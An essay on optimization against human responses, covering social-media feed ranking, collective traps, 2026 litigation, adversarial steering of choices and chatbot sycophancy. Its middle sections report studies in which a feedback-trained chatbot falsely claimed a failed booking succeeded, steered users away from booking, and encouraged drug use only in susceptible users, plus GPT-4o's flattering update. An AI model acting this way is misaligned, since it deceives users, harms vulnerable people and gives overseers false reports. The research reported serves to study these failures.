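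Users help determine what appears in their feeds, along with ranking, because they choose whom to follow and sometimes search for things. Later studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that YouTube viewers often reached extreme political channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions. Many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to these channels step by step. Subscribing to an extreme channel is a deliberate choice, although an earlier recommendation may have introduced the viewer to it.

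### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a social media platform that wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without quite deciding to. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. This would have been fine with salad, but the guest was hoping that somebody would take the chips away.

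In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to another without considering whether to stop. The reflective self thinks ahead and knows when it has had enough, but it can end the session only when the impulsive self loses interest. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self's tendency to want one more item "moreishness".

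Suppose, as a toy example, that a woman could see either of two feeds. On reflection, she values each post in the moreish feed at −1, after subtracting the value of what she could have done with the time. After each post, there is a 0.9 chance that she views another, so she views 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 posts on average and ends up 10 points worse off. She values each post in the useful feed at +1, with a 0.5 chance of viewing another, so she views 2 on average and ends up 2 points better off. A system that ranks feeds by posts viewed will choose the moreish one.

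Kleinberg and colleagues assume that her reflective self foresees that a visit will leave her 10 points worse off, and stays away. The moreish feed can therefore last only if she misjudges it, opens the app out of habit or has some other reason to be there. Suppose she needs to answer a friend's message, which is worth 15 points to her. She still opens the app, because the visit is worth 5 points even with the moreish feed. With the useful feed it would have been worth 17, so the ranking leaves her 12 points worse off per visit. To the company, she looks like a loyal user who views a lot of posts.

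The full model also allows for posts that she wants to see at first and then tires of. Each post is worth *v* while she is interested, and viewing any post costs her *W* in time. After each post, there is a probability *q* that her reflective self is still interested. Once it has had enough, she gets nothing from further posts, but her impulsive self keeps her there with probability *p* each time. On average:

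posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts she wants and the second covers the ones she views after she has had enough. In the table, *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and only the moreishness of the posts varies.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Posts viewed | Net value to her |
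|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As the posts become more moreish, the company sees her sessions double in length, while her benefit falls from 5 points to 0. At a moreishness of 0.9, she would view 14 posts and lose 4 points overall, so she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who quit "cold turkey", abruptly deleting their accounts after heavy use.

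In the model, users benefit very little if the company also measures how many of them come back. The company notices that users quit when moreishness, *p*, is too high, so it lowers *p* to the highest value at which they stay. At that value, users gain nothing from using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies.

The company cannot tell from the length of a session whether it has made the feed better or worse. If *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the posts are not moreish, the woman also views 10 posts, but she gains 10 points instead of none. A moreish post may also be a good one. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, from 2 for posts with no moreishness to 2.4 when *p* is 0.5. The woman then gains 6 points at that level, compared with 5 from posts with no moreishness. If *v* keeps rising at the same rate, her benefit falls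 beyond that point and disappears when *p* is about 0.9.

These numbers are invented, so they don't measure how strongly any real feed makes people want more. The model also assumes that a person's actual preferences are those of her reflective self, which makes considered judgment the standard of error. Unlike models of addiction, it leaves out the way past use can change how much a person wants later. But it does show that a feed can harm its users even if the company doesn't want to exploit them, because the harm comes from the mistake of treating what users do as evidence of what they want. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed for a user would have the same problem if it learned only from her behaviour.

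### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues compared two versions of the Twitter (now X) feed to find out whether a real ranking system gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person could not see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed depends on whom the person follows, but not on any prediction of engagement.

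The participants then read all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they said which emotions they thought the author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about slant and hostility to the other side. The table gives some of the differences between the two timelines in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological timeline.

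| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

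If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63 per cent of the time. A difference of 0.06 would mean that people preferred the ranked tweet about 52 per cent of the time.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences. That is fair for the political tweets, which people wanted less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. It is a little too harsh for the timeline as a whole, where people slightly preferred the ranked tweets. But the improvement is tiny for a system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour for every tweet. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. If they stay longer but hardly like the tweets any better, some of the extra time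 probably comes from something other than getting what they want.

Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranking to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since a company that wants its users to return has a reason to keep them in a good mood. The result is consistent with a system that selects for strong responses of any kind.

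Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by what people say they want, taking each person's roughly twenty tweets and keeping the ten they had rated highest. The result was less angry and less partisan, and it made people happier. However, it achieved this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even when asked what they want to read, people apparently don't mind seeing their opponents insulted, so considered judgment, at least as a quick survey measures it, does not guarantee a more civil feed. In a variant of this feed, breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

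A "no" in the survey also does not prove that reading a tweet was a mistake. Someone may dislike seeing news of a war and still be glad to know about it. And a person answering questions about twenty tweets is not reflecting very deeply, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

The sample also skewed younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53 per cent were under 35, against 33 per cent) and more Democratic. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking. If writers had already learned to produce angry tweets because those do well, the chronological timeline would contain more of them too.

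Evidence on lasting effects is weaker. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side straight after each tweet. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on people's hostility to the other side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A feed could make someone angrier for a minute without changing their general attitude, or ordinary politics could be so polarizing that a few months of different ranking makes little difference. The Facebook and Instagram experiment also could not show what would happen if ranking changed for everyone and writers responded by posting different things.

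### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

The problem described so far is that a ranking system can exploit a user's reactions. Many people could also regret social media even if they judge it accurately.

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure fails for a product that makes life worse for people who don't use it. A student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and jokes. Part of the money she asks for then compensates her for being left out, which would not happen if nobody used Instagram.

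Suppose a month in which nobody at a student's university uses the app is worth $0 to her. A month in which everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$10 because of the time it takes up, and a month in which everyone except her uses it is worth −$50. She would need $40 to leave on her own, so by the usual measure she values the app at $40. But she would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave, herself included.

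Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with real incentives to estimate how much TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers counted the effects on non-users, both platforms had negative value, meaning that the students would on average pay to be rid of each platform for everyone. They also found that large shares of active users preferred each platform not to exist, a situation they call a product market trap.

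The student in the example is right to open the app, because while everyone else is there, she is $40 better off opening it than staying away. Judging the app more accurately would not help her, and more self-control would only leave her excluded. She needs the others to leave at the same time. By contrast, the woman who answers her friend's message and then scrolls through ten posts she doesn't want would be better off stopping after the message, whatever anyone else does.

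The two problems can easily occur together, and wanting the platform to disappear does not by itself show which one a person has. Someone who knows she can't stop scrolling might want it gone for that reason alone, but she would then have little reason to demand money for leaving on her own, since leaving would do her good. The students' positive valuations by the usual measure therefore suggest that self-control is not the whole explanation.

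Experiments in which people quit social media make this harder to interpret. Kleinberg and colleagues, citing Tromholt (2016) and Allcott and colleagues (2022), report that people who quit at researchers' request do not appear less happy, and some appear happier. If quitting while others stay were as bad as the students' valuations imply, we might expect them to feel worse. Perhaps people overestimate what they will miss, and their judgment is at fault. Or perhaps missing a party matters to people in ways that happiness surveys don't measure. Offering people limits on their own phone use tests more directly whether they want less of it, because they can keep the parts they value.

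College students are also especially likely to conduct their social lives through one or two apps, so the result may not apply to a retired person who watches cooking videos and would lose nothing socially by stopping. And students who imagine Instagram disappearing may picture their friends meeting in person, when the friends might move to another app with a similar feed.

### Where the legal cases stand

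In 2026, juries and regulators began to treat the design of social media as a cause of harm separate from the content of posts. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in a New Mexico case. The Los Angeles plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The jury awarded $6 million. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing.

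In a much larger case, American states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August, and on 26 August Meta agreed to settle for up to $17 billion over ten years. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The main settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

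The money is unlikely to change Meta's incentives much. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* gives the company's net profit for the previous quarter as around $16 billion. At that rate, $1.7 billion a year is less than 3 per cent of its profits. The required changes to the apps may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them, and they include the following defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can lift:

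- a limit of two hours a day
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

Meta must also hide the number of likes from under-18s and offer them a feed that is not personalized. That feed would end the search for posts that work on one particular teenager, but only for those who choose it. The time limits, by contrast, apply to a whole age group by default. If a teenager's friends all have to stop at midnight, she misses less by stopping too, so the limits could ease the social pressure to stay online as well as help with self-control. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can still open TikTok, but the settlement gives rival companies an incentive to join in. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

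Thousands of other cases continue, many of them unaffected by the settlement. The local news site Livermore Vine reports that parents and school districts are suing Meta and that Google, Snap and TikTok face similar claims.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission said these features shift users' brains into "autopilot mode". It criticized TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and for offering screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*,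 2026). On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, which Meta rejects (Taha, *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*, 2026).

The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks and switch off infinite scroll after a while. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such changes reduce *p*, the chance of carrying on, by creating moments when the reflective self can take over. If *p* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the average number of unwanted posts at the end of a session would fall from nine to one. Real breaks might have a much smaller effect, especially if users can dismiss them as easily as the existing tools.

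In early November the Commission added a preliminary finding about the ranking itself. It concerns users whose past behaviour leads TikTok to show them one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). The Commission complains that when someone repeatedly watches such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). This is the party host's mistake, and it could be serious if the user has an eating disorder and the videos are about losing weight. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). None of the Commission's findings against either company is a final decision. If it confirms them, it can fine a company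 up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the American verdicts depend on a theory of addiction that experts keep rejecting, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The objection about addiction has some force against a plaintiff who says she was addicted, but less against the broader complaint about design, because people can overuse a product, just as they can overeat, without being addicted. Choosing which posts to put first does resemble editing, but autoplay is harder to see that way.

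Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legal basis of the Commission's finding against Meta, which includes a demand that Meta make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The demand doesn't specify what Meta should rank by instead. Chronological order would have made Twitter users somewhat less angry, but they liked the tweets slightly less overall. Ranking by survey answers would have made them happier but shown them less content from the other political side. Companies would also need to collect far more survey answers than they do now, and people's ratings can be a flawed target, as developers who train chatbots on them have found.

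## Machines trained on human choices and approval

Social media feed software can only select from existing posts. Other systems produce the stimulus themselves, and their developers train them directly on how people respond. In the purest case, researchers built a program solely to steer people's choices.

### Steering people with a model of how they choose

Training a program to steer people's choices takes far more practice than volunteers can supply. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, solved this with two neural networks. They trained the first on records of people playing a simple game until it could predict fairly well what a person would do next. They then trained the second, the adversary, against the first for hundreds of thousands of steps, rewarding it whenever the first network made the choice the researchers wanted. Finally,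 they tested the adversary on real people.

In the first game, a player chooses between a left and a right square about a hundred times, and a smiling or sad face shows whether the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will earn a reward. It tries to make the player favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it cannot give the target more rewards. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

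The adversary did this by timing the rewards. In simulations, it put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. Here is how a game might go, with invented numbers:

| | Target square | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Times the player chooses it | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards the player finds | 22 | 3 |
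| Rate of reward the player sees | 31% | 10% |

The player concludes that the target gives rewards three times as often as the other square. The adversary has led her to a false belief, but it is reasonable given what she saw, and it would normally be correct in a game where the rewards did not depend on what she was about to do. The belief does not reduce her rewards here. She finds 25, the same number she would get by choosing either square every time.

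The adversary's timing had to suit the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of human records. Against this adversary, their model of human players chose the target only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent against the adversary trained on human data.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

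The third task was an investment game in which people could lose money. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units and could invest some with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Playing the partner, an adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. The same method can serve a fair aim as well as an exploitative one. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

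These were small games played by strangers online, and the study is now six years old. Later work has moved on to AI systems that give advice. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes adversarial AI teammates trained against models of how a team distributes its trust. It builds on an earlier model in which average trust depends on how often a teammate has been right (*r*) and wrong (*w*). If both count equally, the formula is:

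average trust = (1 + *r*)/(2 + *r* + *w*)

A teammate with no record starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.33 after one wrong answer, while one that has been right eight times falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. In this model, an adversary that gives good advice early can lie later with little loss of trust, much like the partner in the investment game.

### Do people have adversarial examples?

These cases differ somewhat from the doctored photographs that fool image classifiers. A person would have adversarial examples in the strict sense only if almost invisible changes to a photograph made them confidently misname it.

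Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment that looked for a weaker effect. Researchers made two slightly altered versions of a photograph of a vase, one that a classifier labelled a cat and one that it labelled a truck. They then asked people which version was more cat-like. Neither looked like a cat, and people typically felt their choices were arbitrary. But *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) reports that such alterations did shift people's choices, though far less than they shifted the machines' labels.

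Earlier evidence of this kind was weaker. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined images that look like abstract patterns to people but that networks label with confidence. One image contains an orange curve, and a network labels it a volcano. People had seemed able to guess such labels, but when the researchers offered plausible alternatives, such as a table lamp or a missile, agreement with the network fell to near chance. This criticism applies less to the vase experiment, because its two pictures show the same vase and differ only in the alteration.

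People therefore do not seem to have adversarial examples in the strict sense, but they share some of the machines' sensitivities. The researchers designed the alterations to fool networks, and the effect on people was incidental, like the effect of a cuckoo's call on a bird that cuckoos rarely parasitize. A search that used people's own responses as feedback might find alterations with a stronger effect. Chatbot developers run this kind of search, although they use it to find good answers.

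### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot begins as a network that predicts text. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In this last step, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them with various reward signals and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

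Some of those signals come from human opinion. In one common method, raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a scoring program, the reward model, to their answers:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If raters prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 60 per cent of the time, the flattering reply gets a reward about 0.41 higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards higher rewards, usually with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot previously gave only these two replies, equally often, the odds of flattery after ideal training are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

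| Strength of penalty (β) | How often the chatbot flatters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Raters only slightly preferred flattery, and four in ten chose the frank reply, but a chatbot strongly optimized on their choices almost never gives the frank reply.

Researchers call the result sycophancy. The chatbot agrees with users, flatters them or endorses their actions when it shouldn't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why such replies can score well. People like having their views confirmed. They also rate a reply before its consequences arrive, so a man who is told his resignation letter is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up, send the letter and regret it a week later. And users often can't see what the chatbot did or check whether it was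 right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

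OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and released the model. It had already used their approval to train the model, so the A/B test was unlikely to catch a fault that training had rewarded.

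### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A chatbot that flatters everyone is easy to notice, but Williams and colleagues studied what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

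In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2 per cent gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and behaved properly with the rest. This earns the most approval, because only a chatbot that treats the two groups differently can please both. The background descriptions of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent, but the chatbot still learned to target them when the researchers left out that clue.

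Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because few test questions resemble messages from the users it had learned to exploit.

The experiment shows what training may do if a few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. It can't show how many would, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each kind of reply. The models are also small and old by current standards, although the researchers saw similar behaviour in a model about three times the size.

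### Shaped by approval or seeking it

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with such "different goals than they want for it". But a chatbot can flatter people without having approval as a goal.

A model shaped by approval flatters because flattering replies earned high ratings during training. It doesn't have to represent the ratings, just as someone can like sugar without knowing anything about evolution. A model that seeks approval instead works out what the rater would like and says that. The two behave alike as long as raters enjoy praise. If both learned that a particular rater gives low marks for praise, the model that seeks approval would stop flattering, while the model shaped by approval might well keep doing it.

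The GPT-4o episode fits either description, and a habit of flattery is enough to explain it. The chatbot that targeted susceptible users is a harder case because it adjusted its behaviour to whoever was rating it, but it could have learned two habits, one for people who seem dependent and one for everyone else. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Such written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it can't settle which description is right. However, researchers found in 2026 that some models do learn to aim at what their grader wants.

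### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

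Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so flattery may have made one group more stubborn, or criticism may have made the other more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different things,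 so their results don't contradict each other, but criticism probably explains some of the earlier effect. It is also hard to call the participants' greater confidence an error, because nobody knows who was right in these conflicts.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom regularly talked to a chatbot about personal problems. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral chatbot, but they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow.

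The strongest evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot and others did not. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet on average, people who used it moved away from their initial leanings, and in tasks with a correct answer they became slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 per cent predicted the opposite.

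Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's information outweighed its bias. Someone inclined to keep all the money may hear five reasons to keep it and three to share it, but she learns more from the three if she hadn't already thought of them. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it influenced people less. Sycophancy therefore made the advice worse than it could have been, though not worse than no advice. People may respond differently in a quarrel with a partner, where they care much more about being right.

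A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule that numbers had to be even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary chatbot. Someone who guesses that the numbers must rise by two may see 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, and grow more confident each time. Seeing 8, 2, 20 would have refuted the guess. As in the game with two squares, the person reasons well from a misleading sample.

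### How people rate it

Most of these experiments also asked people what they thought of the chatbot, as did Naveed and Fain (2026) in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They left the first version at its default, told the second to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and told the third to be mildly sycophantic and the fourth extremely so.

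| Study | Versions compared | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic, disapproving | Sycophantic, with quality rated 9–15% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic, chosen by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, default, two sycophantic | Default over objective, with no significant difference between default and sycophantic |
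| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, more sycophantic | Default, rated more useful and more enjoyable |

These seemingly inconsistent results would make sense if approval rises with sycophancy up to some level and then falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", a term Moskowitz used for sugar. If so, companies that follow ratings have no reason to keep making chatbots more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

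The level of sycophancy that people rate most highly may still be bad for accuracy. Naveed and Fain tested their four versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version gave the right final answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic 8.7 per cent. But people who discussed policy with the objective version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default.

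The factual questions came from a separate test, so the participants were not knowingly choosing falsehood. They may also have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. If so, a tactful chatbot could perhaps be both accurate and popular. When another group used the four versions to improve their emails, the final emails were about equally good.

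### What has been tried

Telling a model to be objective is the easiest fix, and in Naveed and Fain's test it made a large difference to accuracy without affecting general knowledge. Some sycophancy remained. When a user said that they really liked a piece of writing, the objective version's feedback became more positive in 65 per cent of comparisons, against 95 per cent for the default. A company that chose between versions by user satisfaction alone would also reject the objective one.

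After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. These changes address the mistake it made that April but don't remove the incentive to please users. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a newer OpenAI model with no special instructions still agreed with the user's stated opinion 72 to 80 per cent of the time. A neutral model would agree about half the time.

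Changing the training data has not reliably removed the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the data, but the harmful behaviour barely declined. The model did score better on safety tests, which could have made developers overconfident. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

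Measures aimed at the user have not done much better. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies affected people's judgment just as much when people knew an AI had written them, and that a colder, more machine-like tone made no difference. Because their participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. However, those participants chose among three unlabelled chatbots just after talking to each about a personal problem, and those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best. Someone who decides beforehand that they want criticism and writes an instruction asking for it might choose differently.

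## What people do for themselves: seeking strong rewards and restricting access to them

Someone who tells a chatbot in advance to criticize them is guarding against praise they expect to enjoy. People also arrange strong rewards for themselves without any company's help. In one of the most extreme cases, a woman could adjust an electric current in her own brain.

### The woman with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old patient with an electrode in her right thalamus, a region that relays sensations to the rest of the brain. According to *The Erotic Button*, a popular retelling, a herniated disc had left her in constant pain that drugs and surgery had failed to relieve. Her doctors hoped electrical current from the electrode would help, and they let her control it. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations.

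Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report. The patient found she could heighten the pleasure by leaving the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength, though this never led to orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current.

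The patient found the settings that produced this sensation herself, with immediate feedback from each turn of the dial. The doctors had chosen the site to treat pain, and no one else was trying to produce the sensation.

She does not seem to have had any false belief about what the dial would do, unlike a gambler who misjudges the odds. She was clearly making a mistake by the standard of welfare. Her considered judgment is harder to identify, because she sometimes begged someone to limit her access to the device and then demanded it back after a short break. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about the "unwilling addict", who acts on a desire that he wishes he did not have. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* applies this idea to people whose brain stimulators impair their control over their impulses. Frankfurt's description fits this patient on the days when she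 asked for help, but not when she wanted the device back. Only the damage to the rest of her life gives us much reason to trust her requests for help over her demands for the device.

She may not have enjoyed the stimulation very much. *The Erotic Button* quotes the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who saw a "massive explanatory gap" between her not very pleasant experience and her intense desire to repeat it. He explains the gap by arguing that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, so a person can want something intensely without liking it much. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that only a small and fragile circuit generates pleasure, while the system behind wanting is large and robust.

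In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) stimulated neurons in rats' amygdalas whenever the rats approached a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod and would cross a barrier to reach it. According to *The Erotic Button*, they preferred the rod to a lever that stimulated their brains without a shock, but once the stimulation stopped, they buried the rod, as rats normally do. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an older report on two patients, found that they would stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

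According to the case report, the woman did feel pleasure, so the retelling goes too far in concluding that she cannot have. But if her desire was much stronger than her enjoyment, she was overrating the next burst of current, even judged only by how it would feel.

We can't infer from one patient how most people would behave with such a dial. She had a history of alcohol abuse and years of severe pain, and doctors are more likely to publish a case like hers than one in which a patient uses the device as instructed. Mind Hacks mentions only a few other cases, including a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his stimulator on and off. Her case does show that a person can carry out a harmful search alone, at least when one dial controls the reward.

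### Home-made sweets, spirits and planned binges

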